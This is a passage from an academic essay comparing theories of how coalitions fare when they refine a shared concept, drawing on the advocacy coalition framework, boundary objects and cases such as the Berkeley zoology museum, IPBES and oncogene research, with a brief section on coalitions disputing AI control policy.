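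The coordination network also changed a lot. Of all the ties found in either the first or the second survey, only about 10% were found in both. Between the second and third surveys, the figure was 36%. Some of this turnover may reflect changes in which organisations the researchers covered, and two allies can stop meeting without changing sides. Still, this much turnover is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same partners work together for a decade.

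Switzerland is an unusual place to test the theory, because Swiss politicians expect to compromise and opponents often work together. Kammerer and Ingold take the fact that beliefs matter even there as a sign that beliefs have a strong influence. This habit of compromise might also explain why policy core beliefs mattered no more than secondary ones, since organisations that expect to bargain with opponents have more reason to cooperate on details.

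The effect of coordination on belief gives some support to the argument for starting with a vague concept, because that argument depends on members becoming more flexible as they work together. A coalition whose members never meet would gain nothing by waiting to refine its concept.

### Naming the tier after the split

Critics can object that the theory is circular. A defender can call a threshold a core matter if the coalition breaks up over it and a secondary one if the coalition survives, so no outcome could count against the prediction.

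Sabatier's definition of a core policy preference includes having been "a major source of cleavage for some time". If a belief counts as core partly because it divides people, the claim that disputes over core beliefs divide people is partly true by definition.

Defenders can reasonably reply that researchers should assign beliefs to tiers first, since they can observe a belief's scope and past divisions over it before the next refinement. Kammerer and Ingold did something similar when they coded the same seven policy core beliefs in every round. A researcher studying a coalition could classify each proposed change as core or secondary before members vote on it, then see who leaves. This method would suit changes of position on AI bills, because amendments are public and dated.

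The reply works only if researchers can classify beliefs reliably, and they often struggle to. Ingold and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between tiers can be hard to set and that some inconsistent findings depend on how a researcher defines or measures a policy core belief. In the car pollution case, for example, a belief's tier can depend on where the researcher draws the edge of the subsystem. A good test would therefore have at least two people classify each change independently and report how often they disagreed.

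### Interests, trust and common enemies

Shared beliefs may also be credited with cohesion that has other causes. Schlager's main complaint was that Sabatier did not explain why people who agree would bother to cooperate, since any of them could let the others lobby and still enjoy the result. She drew on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how groups manage shared resources without a government forcing them to. Ostrom found that such groups last when members divide costs and benefits fairly, can check on one another and can punish those who cheat.

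On this account, a refinement can drive out a member by changing who pays. The farmers' union in the river alliance might agree with everyone else about how serious the pollution is and what causes it, but still leave over the nitrate limit because its members would bear most of the cost. A theory that classes the limit as a secondary belief would predict that the union stays.

Some research on the framework also finds that factors other than shared beliefs affect coalitions. Sabatier reports that, in the offshore oil study, self-interest mattered more to organisations with economic aims than to those with ideological ones. He also cites Nohrstedt, who found in 2005 that political actors traded away some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues reviewed 45 documents on the framework in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* and concluded that trust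 and access to resources also affect how well coalitions coordinate.

The effect of a common enemy is harder to separate from that of shared belief, because the theory already includes the devil shift. Ingold and colleagues cite research in which shared beliefs predicted cooperation better in hostile policy areas than in collaborative ones. They suggest that people who perceive a threat seek out those who think like them. If so, agreement may hold a coalition together only while its members feel threatened. People who agree on very little can also act together against something. Kammerer and Ingold recount that a draft revision of Switzerland's main climate law failed in parliament in 2017 after left-wing and green parties rejected it along with right-wing ones. Critics on one side called it too lenient, and those on the other called it too strict.

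Sabatier argued that trust and shared beliefs make cooperation easier, and that the devil shift makes its benefits look larger than they are. Weak coordination also takes so little effort, he argued, that members have less reason to leave it to others. He conceded, however, that no study had tested these explanations for why coalitions form and last. There is better evidence against the simple view that organisations choose partners for their power. Besides Weible's finding on marine areas, Kammerer and Ingold found no sign that organisations preferred to coordinate with those they considered influential.

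Another of the original hypotheses could account for the farmers' union. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected leaders of organisations with a cause to have less freedom in the positions they take than leaders of organisations with material interests. A trade association can change its position when its costs change, but a conservation group that did so would have to explain itself to its supporters. The tiers should then predict the behaviour of campaign groups fairly well and that of companies rather badly. This qualification is sensible, but it leaves the theory weakest for coalitions that include both kinds of organisation, as many coalitions that have to define their concept do.

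The rival explanations also differ on when members should leave. If fear of an opponent kept members in the coalition, they should tolerate even a core refinement while the threat lasts and drift away once it has passed, whether or not the wording has changed. If shared core beliefs kept them there, the opponent's defeat alone should not make them leave.

### Fields too young to have a core

Sabatier built the theory for policy areas in which people have argued for years. In a new area, people may lack settled beliefs for a coalition to share. Garic (2025), in *A Three‐Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, cites an estimate that a new subsystem takes up to a decade to mature.

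Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations in three young policy areas in Switzerland: fracking for gas and oil in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 organisations), national policy on food waste (47) and national policy on antimicrobial resistance (37). To measure policy core beliefs, they asked each organisation how much priority to give to aims such as environmental protection and economic efficiency. To measure secondary beliefs, they asked which policy instruments it supported. They then sorted the organisations into two groups, once by priorities and once by instruments, to see whether those with the same priorities also wanted the same instruments.

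Organisations' divisions over priorities mostly did not match their divisions over policy instruments. On fracking, six green and left-wing organisations had different priorities from the rest, while four others differed on instruments because they opposed a ban. On food waste and antimicrobial resistance, most organisations had much the same priorities, and the main disputes were over instruments. In the antimicrobial case, five bodies representing farmers, the meat trade, pharmacists and vets strongly opposed market-based measures.

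Yet those five did coordinate with the larger group. When Ingold and colleagues asked organisations whom they coordinated with, the five reported 24% of their possible ties to the larger group, while that group's members reported only 16% of the possible ties among themselves.

These findings give mixed support to the prediction about refinement. They suggest that organisations can work together despite disagreeing about instruments, as the theory predicts. But they also show that organisations with the same priorities split into camps when asked about instruments, which makes it harder to treat such questions as minor. The samples are small, and because each survey captured a single moment, the findings don't show what happened to a coalition after a decision. The sorting method also divided organisations into two groups even when their priorities barely differed, which would produce a poor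 match on its own. And "environmental protection" is such a general aim that another researcher might have called it a deep core belief.

A defender can reply that people in a young field can copy policy core beliefs from neighbouring areas where those beliefs have had longer to develop, as Ingold and colleagues note. Someone who has spent years on chemical safety, for example, may arrive in a new field already convinced that companies should prove a product safe before selling it. The coalition then has core beliefs from the start, though different members may have brought different ones.

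Refining a concept early could also have a different effect from the one the theory predicts for mature coalitions. Members of a young coalition may find out what they believe only when they see a draft definition. That definition would then help create the policy core, and the departures that followed would show where the coalitions were going to form. The title of Sabatier and Anne Brasher's 1993 study of Lake Tahoe, *From Vague Consensus to Clearly-Differentiated Coalitions*, describes this process well.

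### Allowing for looser coalitions

Evidence of this kind led the theory's supporters, including Jenkins-Smith, to revisit their definition of a coalition in *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions* (Weible, Ingold and colleagues, 2020). Wesche and colleagues explain that the framework originally treated similar beliefs as the main driver of coordination. They cite the 2020 article for the newer view that beliefs remain essential but several other factors also help or hinder coordination. They also cite it on the resources that coalitions use, such as money, public support, scientific data and access to people in authority.

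This allows for coalitions in which members agree on less and stay for other reasons as well. Weible and Adam Henry went further in a conference paper, *Advocacy Coalitions: Beyond the Archetype and Toward Dynamism and Diversity*. They think the usual picture of a coalition, in which varied members with similar beliefs coordinate for a long time, best fits established issues and long, intense conflicts in advanced democracies. They also think this picture has begun to hold research back, and they propose a classification that allows for more variety and change. Other researchers had already written of "ephemeral coalitions" and "coalitions of convenience" in young policy areas.

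The looser definition describes real alliances better, but it makes the prediction about refinement harder to disprove. If a coalition breaks up over a secondary matter, a defender of the prediction can dismiss the case by calling it a coalition of convenience. As with the tiers, researchers should therefore say what kind of coalition it is, and how much its members agree on, before it refines its shared concept.

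### The tiers in a dispute about controlling AI

Arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity show what the tiers would mean for a coalition in a young field. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They sorted the claims in each argument into facts about the present, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers to find where the arguments conflicted.

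On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

One of their pairs is the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over an AI system far more capable than humans. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

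In Sabatier's terms, the two men share a deep core belief, that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about the policy core. The policy core includes beliefs about how serious a problem is and what causes it, so it covers forecasts and causal claims as well as values. A computing threshold for extra legal duties, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, would be a secondary matter. The theory predicts that a coalition containing people of both opinions could raise or lower the threshold and keep its members. It would probably lose some if it adopted a statement that permanent control is impossible, even though everyone in it wanted to prevent extinction.

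Koçak and colleagues chose pairs of opposing conclusions, so their results show what divides opponents but only suggest what might divide allies. A company whose next model would fall just above the threshold might also care more about it than the theory implies.

Their findings also raise a problem for the theory. Sabatier expected policy core beliefs to resist new information because they are largely about values. The beliefs that divide people over AI are mostly about what will happen and why, and Koçak and colleagues think disagreements over forecasts can shrink as evidence comes in. If they are right, an AI coalition's policy core may be less stable than that of a coalition concerned with land or fisheries. A surprising new AI model could change some members' forecasts within a few months, and they might leave even though the shared concept had stayed the same.

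## The view that groups can cooperate without agreeing on a definition

The two views described so far both make agreement central, whether real or only apparent. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer thought people could work together without either kind. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), they wrote that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation", in science or in any other kind of work. In their account, groups need something that each can use for its own purposes and still recognise as the thing the others are using. They called this a boundary object.

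### What people wanted from a museum

Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist who had inherited a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She made the zoologist Joseph Grinnell its first director. Star and Griesemer used letters, field notebooks and other papers to work out what each group wanted from the museum in the years before Grinnell died in 1939.

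Grinnell wanted to extend Darwin's theory of evolution. Darwin had said little about how an animal's surroundings change, and Grinnell thought these changes drove natural selection. To study them, he needed detailed records, kept over decades, of which animals lived where. Alexander cared little for theory, but she saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a careful record of it. Amateur collectors liked camping and outwitting animals, and hoped to contribute to science and gain respect for conservation.

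Trappers mostly wanted money. Alexander complained in 1911 that it was almost impossible to persuade one to kill an animal without hitting it on the head and breaking its skull. The university's administrators wanted funds and prestige to compete with the older universities in the east. When Alexander resented the university president for valuing her museum in dollars, Grinnell told her that such men "don't know any better".

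These people could work together because each group produced something that another could use. A collector who caught an animal only had to preserve it in a standard way, tag it, and write down where, when and in what habitat it was found. One of Grinnell's handouts instructed students to record the altitude and the county, and to "attend minutely to proper punctuation".

Grinnell and his colleagues then listed the species found in each place and used the lists to map where groups of species lived. They laid these maps over maps of environmental features and looked for the features whose boundaries best matched the edges of the animals' ranges. Those features were the most likely to limit where the animals could live. A collector could contribute to this research without understanding it or even believing in evolution.

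Star and Griesemer thought Grinnell's strict methods worked because they specified how people should collect but not why. The methods also had to be fairly simple, since too many rules would have spoiled the camping trips and put off the farmers and trappers who supplied animals.

### Four types of boundary object

A boundary object has to be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough for everyone to recognise it. Groups define it loosely when they use it together and more tightly in their own work. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum, and did not claim that their list was complete:

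- A repository is an ordered and indexed collection, such as the museum itself. People can take what they need from it without having to negotiate over what it is for.
- An ideal type is a simplified description that fits no single case exactly. The example from the museum is the species. No actual bird is identical to the description of its species, but collectors and biologists could both use the description to talk about what they had found.
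- Coincident boundaries give several groups the same outline to fill in differently. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided the same state into ecological "life zones".
- A standardised form records the same information in the same way wherever people use it. Collectors filled one in whenever they obtained an animal.

The outline of California was especially useful. It gave Grinnell a region small enough to study closely, the administrators could say they were serving the people of the state, and the amateurs were protecting the wildlife they knew. A state border is also exact, so the case for vagueness seems to need a qualification. A shared concept can be exact about one thing, such as where a project stops, if it leaves members free to pursue their own aims.

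A coalition's shared concept is probably most like an ideal type. No actual forest exactly fits the idea of "sustainability," just as no actual bird exactly fits the description of its species.

The museum is weaker evidence for cooperation without agreement than it first appears. Star and Griesemer report that many participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, which Sabatier might have counted as a policy core belief. Those who did not, such as the trappers, took part for money. Alexander also paid the salaries, approved the expeditions and could dismiss staff, so few people could defy methods she supported.

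The surviving records may also make the museum look more harmonious than it was. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they told the story mainly from the viewpoint of the director and his patron, whose papers the university had kept. A collector who gave up in annoyance would probably have left little trace in those papers.

### Star's correction of 2010

*Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the article had more than 6,300 citations on Google Scholar by April 2016. Many readers took only one idea from it, that different groups can interpret the same thing differently. Star returned to the subject in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010) and argued that this "interpretive flexibility" was one of three components of a boundary object.

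The second component is the work people have to do. An online introduction, *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, explains that for Star these objects arise when groups with different interests need the same information or have to complete a task together. The third is that people "tack back and forth" between the loose version they share and the precise versions they use separately.

In the river alliance described earlier, a record of water samples could have all three components. The anglers might use it to choose where to fish, the water company to plan repairs, and the conservation groups to study insects. All of them need samples, and none can afford to test the whole river alone. Each would make a more specific version of the record for its own use, then bring new samples and questions back to the others. The phrase "clean river" on the alliance's website has the flexibility but may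 lack the other two components, since members can repeat it without using it in their work.

According to Huvila and colleagues, Star also argued that an object does not work in this way between communities that are too large and varied or too small and alike. Their summary includes no threshold, so this condition is hard to apply to a coalition in advance.

### Local and common definitions

Star and Griesemer's account implies a prediction about coalitions that refine a concept, though they were not writing about that case. If groups cooperate through a loose shared version of a concept and use precise versions in their own work, one group can refine its own version without disturbing what the others rely on. Refinement should therefore be harmless while it stays within one group, but disruptive when that group's version becomes compulsory for all.

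Suppose the conservation groups decide that a river is clean only if a certain mayfly lives in it. If they use this test only in their own surveys, the anglers can go on judging the river by its trout. If the alliance adopts the test as its official definition, the anglers' catches no longer count as evidence of a clean river, and the water company becomes accountable for an insect it has never monitored. The same test therefore forces the other members to change what they do only when it becomes the official definition.

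On this view, the main question about a new definition is who has to use it. On the other two views, it would be how precise the definition is or whether it touches the policy core. A technical detail could break up a coalition if every member had to adopt it, while a statement about the fundamental causes of pollution might do no damage if it appeared only in one member's own leaflet.

Grinnell's methods are a problem for this prediction, because he imposed precise rules on everyone and the museum flourished. Star and Griesemer answer that protocols which simply impose one group's vision are "sure to fail", whereas the museum's protocols recorded how its groups had reconciled their demands. Collectors who followed them kept their hobby and gained scientific recognition, and trappers could sell their skins. The prediction therefore needs narrowing. A common rule should do little harm if it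 concerns how members carry out a task they already do, leaves their aims unchanged and demands little of them. A standard bottle for taking water samples would meet all three conditions, unlike the mayfly test.

A coalition could also break up without any refinement of its shared concept. Huvila and colleagues suggest that a boundary object can survive changes to itself better than changes to the communities around it, and they cite research in which reorganisations destroyed such objects. For example, the alliance might stop using its shared record if the water company sold its laboratory or two angling clubs merged. A researcher who looked only at how the alliance defined a clean river would miss these causes.

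### People whom a standard leaves out

If a coalition does impose one version of its shared concept, somebody usually does not fit it. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, examined what happens to information that the designer of a system discards as irrelevant or outside its scope. Residual categories include "none of the above" on a questionnaire and "not elsewhere classified" in official statistics. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories, for jobs that too few people held to be worth listing. Star pointed out that this rule would treat even the prime minister's job as too insignificant to list.

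Her main example is the early history of AIDS. An early name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency", although gay men were not the only people who had it. Cases among health workers and blood transfusion recipients remained a puzzle for several years. Most public health officials also took years to recognise that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends. An error in a definition can evidently go uncorrected if the people who apply it do not look for the cases that would reveal it.

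Refining a shared definition can also leave out some of a coalition's members. If the river alliance adopted a definition of pollution that covered only chemicals, a canoeing club that had joined because of litter might stay on the membership list but find that meetings never dealt with litter. This exclusion is easy to overlook because the club has not objected and nobody has asked it to leave.

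People left out in this way may organise if there are enough of them. In Star's example, a lone teenager in 1979 with Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, is merely isolated, while someone who shares the status of "Other" with 20 million people may have the beginnings of a social movement. During the 1980s, AIDS activists picketed, held sit-ins and directly pressured researchers and drug companies. Breast cancer patients later adopted the same approach.

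Star described a cycle in which new standards produce residual categories, which lead people to create new boundary objects. Katie King, who works in women's studies, saw this cycle in the history of the word "bisexual". The word first referred to a possibility in Freud's theory, then to something nobody could classify, then to a gay political category for everything left over, and finally to a feminist identity with its own political meaning.

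A refinement that drives members out of one coalition could therefore help to create another. If so, the people who leave should have their exclusion in common, even if their beliefs differ considerably, and should gather around another fairly loose concept. The examples make this plausible but do not show how often it happens, because Star chose groups that became visible. Most people who tick "none of the above" presumably never meet.

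### A specification that fed a dispute

Software teams are a good place to look for boundary objects because people with different skills have to work from the same documents. Barrett and Oborn (2010) studied boundary objects in teams whose members came from different cultures, and found that these objects could come to contribute to conflict. Their related working paper, *Knowledge Sharing in Cross-Cultural Software Teams*, is a field study of how the system specification, which sets out what the software has to do, and formal coordination affected a Jamaican and Indian team's performance and ability to share knowledge. Differences and conflict within the team harmed knowledge sharing.

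A specification could make matters worse if one side treats it as a sketch to improve as the work goes on and the other treats it as a promise. The second side would then see every change as a breach of faith, even though the first sees it as progress. This fits the prediction, since only one of the two readings can govern the project. But the team also had to cope with cultural differences, so the shared document cannot explain all of its troubles. Employees also seldom resign over a specification, so the case provides evidence about coordination but hardly any about membership.

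Conflict over a shared object can also be useful. In *Building bridges, burning bridges*, a case study of software developers who worked in different places, McCarthy, O'Raghallaigh and colleagues (2020) found that boundary objects could bring a team together and help its members disagree constructively. How well the objects worked depended partly on whether people were willing to deal with differences in structure, identity and culture. A coalition whose members argue over a draft definition may therefore be working better than one whose members don't comment on it.

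### Does "resilience" connect the fields that use it?

Ecologists, engineers and psychologists all use the word "resilience", roughly to mean the capacity of a system or a person to respond to change. Some researchers hoped that the word would help these fields understand one another. Baggio, Brown and Hellebrandt (2015) tested this in *Boundary Object or Bridging Concept?* by analysing the network of citations between publications on resilience. If the concept connected the fields, papers in each field should regularly cite papers in the others.

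Baggio and colleagues found that most publications on resilience, apart from a few specific papers, cited only work from their own field. They concluded that resilience was a boundary object to some extent, because the fields shared some understanding of it, but was more limited as a bridge between them. They saw some signs of a connection in research on social-ecological systems, which treats people and their environment together, but thought this research might be turning into a field of its own.

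This result is less damaging to Star's account than it looks. The trappers in California never read Grinnell's papers, and he had no need to cite them. Groups that cooperate through a boundary object can keep their work almost entirely separate, so successful cooperation of this kind might produce roughly this pattern of few citations between fields. But the same pattern would appear if several fields had simply happened to adopt the same word. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to find out whether the fields had any joint task, which citations do not record.

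Other researchers have argued about whether to make resilience more precise. Brand and Jax, in an article included in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, proposed that ecologists use a clearly specified, measurable concept, perhaps called "ecosystem resilience", while everyone else keeps a wide and vague one for working across disciplines. Their proposal makes local refinement a deliberate policy, and giving the precise version its own name seems a sensible way to stop it from spreading by accident.

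The proposal assumes that the groups really do share the vague version of the concept. Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) doubted this in *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*. They described a "troubled dialogue" from which social scientists may feel detached, and looked for the reason in resilience's meanings and core ideas in ecology and elsewhere. A concept that developed in one field may carry that field's assumptions even when nobody has imposed a definition.

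### From ecosystem services to nature's contributions to people

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, a UN-backed body that assesses the state of nature for governments, offers a closer test because it replaced its shared concept. That concept, "ecosystem services", refers to the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination and clean water. In January 2018, Sandra Díaz and colleagues explained in the journal *Science* why the platform had turned to "nature's contributions to people" instead.

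Díaz and colleagues thought that natural scientists and economists had dominated research on ecosystem services, and that this research had largely failed to engage other social scientists and many local people, including indigenous communities. In Star's terms, the old concept had left these groups in a residual category, and the new one was an attempt to bring them in. The new concept covered harm from nature, such as disease, as well as benefits. One form of it was a list of 18 general categories for comparing places around the world, and the other let people in a particular place describe nature in their own categories. These two forms closely resemble the loose common version and precise local versions in Star's account.

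The change still started a dispute. Ecosystem services researchers replied that their field already dealt with culture and drew on the social sciences, so a new name was unnecessary and likely to confuse people. Leon Braat, who edited *Ecosystem Services*, published five reasons why the journal would not have accepted the article in *Science*.

As predicted, the people who objected most were those whose version had lost its official place. But they had also spent years working with the old term, and several of them probably took the criticism of their field personally, which would have led to the same complaints. The joint work continued despite the quarrel. Governments approved the platform's global assessment in 2019 with the new term in it, and the platform kept "ecosystem services" in its own name. Researchers could also keep using the old term in their own papers, which may be why the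 dispute was still only about words. Star's account suggests that more of them would have refused to take part if the platform had been able to forbid the old term everywhere.

### Power, and a concept that fits almost anything

Critics complain that research on boundary objects neglects power. According to doc.surf's *boundary object*, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard found the usual account too mechanical and thought it ignored politics between groups. Isto Huvila went further, using the example of archaeological reports to argue that creating a boundary object is always to some degree an expression of hegemony, or one group's dominance over others.

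Star and Griesemer were aware of the problem. They listed coercion and silencing among the other ways to deal with conflicting views, and thanked a referee for pointing out the limits of a model based on cooperation. Listing coercion as a separate approach only partly answers the problem, because a powerful member can offer the others a useful object and pressure them at the same time. Alexander did something like this with her money at the museum.

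This omission matters for a coalition because the prediction depends on whose version becomes the common one. Whoever pays the staff or drafts the members' bill probably has the best chance of setting it, but the theory does not account for this. The theory can include a distinction that Huvila and colleagues take from Levina and Vaast, between objects that managers promote as a bridge between groups and objects that people use as one. A definition that a coalition's leaders announce is of the first kind until members start using it. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether members cite the definition in their own submissions and reports, or only in the coalition's.

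The breadth of the idea is a more serious problem. Huvila and colleagues list water, cancer, gender, musical scores, metaphors and rooms among the things researchers have interpreted as boundary objects. If anything that two groups understand differently counts, then every coalition has a boundary object, and the idea can't explain why some coalitions thrive and others collapse.

Star's two neglected components could solve this problem because they rule out many cases. A researcher would have to name the task the groups share and show that each group has its own precise version of the concept and moves between that version and the common one. As with Sabatier's tiers, the researcher would need to do this before the coalition refines its concept.

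Many slogans would not meet this stricter standard, so the theory would not apply to coalitions that share only such a slogan. It should work better for coalitions that share a draft treaty, a set of measurements or a bill. These coalitions may also find it harder to refine the concept locally. Members can keep separate definitions for their own surveys and leaflets, but a law normally has one definition that applies to all of them.

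## The view that a clear definition strengthens a coalition

A coalition that wants a law must eventually put one definition in its bill. On the views described so far, a coalition can survive this step under the right conditions. On a fourth view, the step makes the coalition stronger, and members who put it off leave themselves weak.

### Signing without knowing what you have signed

Suppose the river alliance asks the water company to sign a pledge to keep the river clean. The company's lawyers will want to know whether this means collecting litter or rebuilding a sewage works. If nobody can tell them, the safe answer is no, even if the company would have agreed to most of what the alliance wants. Likewise, a government cannot tell whether a treaty against cluster munitions would cover its own weapons until someone defines the term.

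Opponents can also use a vague phrase. A pig farm that pollutes the river can print "proud to support a clean river" on its lorries, and the alliance has no agreed definition to cite in response. Meta's critics had one once the open-source AI definition was published, so they no longer had to rely on their own idea of what "open" ought to mean.

A vague definition does the most harm after members have made promises. If every member of the alliance promises to cut its pollution "substantially", a farmer who cuts it by 2% can claim to have kept the promise. The water company, which has spent heavily on new filters, cannot prove otherwise and has less reason to spend anything next year. If the members had agreed on a maximum amount of fertiliser per hectare, the company could ask to see the farmer's invoices. Ostrom found that groups sharing a resource last when members can check on one another.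 This supports the argument, because members cannot check whether a promise was kept unless they know what it required.

There is less direct evidence that vagueness damages joint work, but Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, recounts one example from Beth Bechky's study of engineers, technicians and assemblers at a factory that made semiconductor production equipment. The engineers found their own drawings clear because they knew how the designs had come about. The assemblers, who had to build from the drawings, found them too abstract and ambiguous. The two groups cleared up their misunderstandings by talking through the drawings or using what Bechky called a "tangible definition".

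Lee also thinks the theory of boundary objects depends more on standards than many of its readers notice, since at least two of Star and Griesemer's four types require standardisation. Yet she does not conclude that people need standards before they can start. She spent a year observing specialists from several fields design a museum exhibition without an established way of working together. They used documents and other objects to work out where one group's job ended and another's began, and she argued that researchers should stop treating such disorder as a special case. A new coalition might therefore reach a clear definition by working together, in which case insisting on one at the first meeting would be premature. The factory is also an easy case for clarity, since an assembler has to build one particular machine, whereas members of a campaign can often postpone the equivalent decision.

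### The nine organisations, now cautious

Suppose the nine organisations in the earlier example are cautious instead of hopeful, so that each joins only if it can accept every possible reading of the shared concept. Their preferences still run from 10 to 90, and each still accepts any reading within 25 points of its preference.

No organisation now accepts a concept that could mean anything from 20 to 80, because accepting a measure of 20 requires a preference of 45 or less and accepting 80 requires one of 55 or more. If the concept is narrowed to between 40 and 60, the three organisations that prefer 40, 50 and 60 accept it. If it is fixed at exactly 50, five accept it, those that prefer 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70.

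Refining the concept therefore makes the cautious coalition grow, although it made the hopeful one shrink. The organisations want the same things and are equally willing to compromise in both versions, so the direction of the effect depends entirely on whether they read ambiguity with hope or caution. Both versions end with the same five members because no ambiguity remains once the measure is fixed.

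Real coalitions probably attract both kinds of organisation. If there is one hopeful and one cautious organisation at each of the nine positions, only the nine hopeful ones belong while the concept is open from 20 to 80. When the members fix it at 50, four of them leave and five cautious organisations join, so membership rises from nine to ten. A researcher who counted only departures would conclude that the definition had damaged the coalition, and one who compared only the totals would miss that almost half the original members had left.

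Which concept draws more organisations depends on the balance between hopeful and cautious ones. If there were two hopeful organisations for every cautious one, making 27 in all, the open concept would draw eighteen and the fixed one fifteen. If there were two cautious organisations for every hopeful one, the open concept would draw nine and the fixed one fifteen.

Organisations are probably more cautious than the voters in the candidate experiment. An organisation that trusts the coalition's leaders should be less cautious, since it may expect them to choose an interpretation it can accept. A coalition might therefore do well to keep its concept vague among long-standing partners and define it precisely before approaching organisations it doesn't know.

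The example also shows two limits to the case for clarity. First, a group of cautious organisations cannot meet under a vague concept and define it together, because none of them would come to the meeting, so somebody outside the group has to propose the definition. Second, a clear definition helps only if it is also moderate. If the founder preferred 90 and fixed the concept there, only the three organisations at 70, 80 and 90 would join.

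### A theory with instructions attached

In cancer research in the 1970s and 1980s, something precise quickly brought many groups together. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied this case in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), using interviews, laboratory visits and documents collected up to 1986. Cancer is a name for more than a hundred diseases that all involve uncontrolled cell growth. Immunologists, geneticists, hormone specialists and others had each studied it with their own methods, and until the mid-1970s none of them had the tools to test a theory of cancer at the molecular level.

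Oncogene theory and recombinant DNA techniques then became available together. The theory held that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The techniques let researchers test this by cutting, copying and recombining genes, including those of humans and other animals. Fujimura called the combination a standardised package, meaning a clearly defined set of conventions for action that leaves less to individual judgement and to trial and error. The theory gave researchers a gene to look for and a way to interpret what they found, and the techniques gave them the steps for getting from one to the other. Her later chapter in *Science as Practice and Culture*, edited by Pickering, discusses such packages alongside boundary objects.

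Standardisation made the package easy to adopt. By 1982 a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes for cloning genes. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, recalled giving a gene to a student who had never done such work. The student worked out about 1,000 units of its sequence in seven months, and machines later made such tasks routine. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes (pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene) that a technician spent all day making and posting them. It eventually handed its stocks to a non-profit collection that supplied them for little more than the cost of shipping.

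People adopted the package for very different reasons. Tumour virus researchers had faced criticism for contributing little to the understanding of human cancer, and oncogenes gave them a way to contribute more. Molecular biologists gained entry to a well-funded field. Officials at the National Cancer Institute could justify the nearly $1 billion they had spent on virus research, and the institute's director found oncogenes easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. Graduate students got experiments that would produce publishable results within a few years, and one said his professor had advised him to go where the funding was.

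The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, the year it created the category. By 1987 it listed 648, worth $103.2 million. Some of this growth may come from researchers relabelling their existing work to fit the new category. But funding for genetic manipulation in cancer research, which does not depend on the new label, also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

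This is good evidence that precision can attract people who want different things. It also suggests a mechanism that the argument about promises leaves out. The laboratories joined because clear instructions made joining easy, and nobody had to check whether the others had kept their word. A coalition could copy this by giving members a model bill and a briefing for legislators along with its definition.

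The package's theory was less precise than its instructions. Fujimura notes that oncogene researchers had many small disputes about specifics and proposed several ways in which a normal gene might turn cancerous. The theory's promoters offered it as a single explanation for cancers that others had blamed on chemicals, radiation, hormones or viruses, so specialists in each could find their own subject in it. This combination of exact instructions and a broad theory resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements.

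Money makes the case harder to interpret. Fujimura thinks that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had already joined, and that grants, jobs and cheap materials drew in more people each year. Clear procedures may have started the process without sustaining it. The laboratories also competed with each other much of the time and shared no political demand, so they were a coalition only in a loose sense. And a scholar picked out this package after it had succeeded, as with the famous vague ideas discussed earlier. A fair test would include well-specified research programmes that nobody adopted.

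### How a broad term can collapse

Organisational effectiveness, by contrast, was once a leading idea in the study of organisations but later declined. Hirsch and Levin (1999) trace this history in *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*. They call organisational effectiveness an umbrella construct, a broad concept that researchers use to cover and explain many different things, and propose that such concepts go through a life cycle.

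The cycle begins with excitement, when a new term seems to connect work that people had done separately. Hospitals, schools and steelworks can all be more or less effective, so researchers who study any of them have a reason to use the word. Researchers then challenge the term's validity by asking whether it refers to any one thing. One hospital might save more patients than its neighbour but spend twice as much and exhaust its nurses, so two researchers could rank the hospitals in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

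Supporters of the term respond by sorting its meanings into types, a stage that Hirsch and Levin call "tidying up with typologies". For example, they might separate effectiveness in reaching goals from effectiveness in keeping staff. This answers the critics but weakens the case for the umbrella term, because a researcher who can study staff turnover under its own name has little need for the broader one. Effectiveness eventually collapsed as an umbrella term, though research on its components continued to thrive.

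Collapse is presumably not inevitable. A challenged term might end up with a definition that most people accept, or people might keep using it for decades while they argue about what it means, as seems to have happened with "sustainability."

Advocates of clarity can argue that "effectiveness" fell out of favor as a research term because nobody had defined it before people began asking what it meant. Defenders of vagueness can reply that the term did well until somebody insisted on precision. The order of events fits both accounts, so choosing between them requires knowing whether interest was already declining before the challenge began. A comparison with umbrella terms whose founders defined them at the outset would also help.

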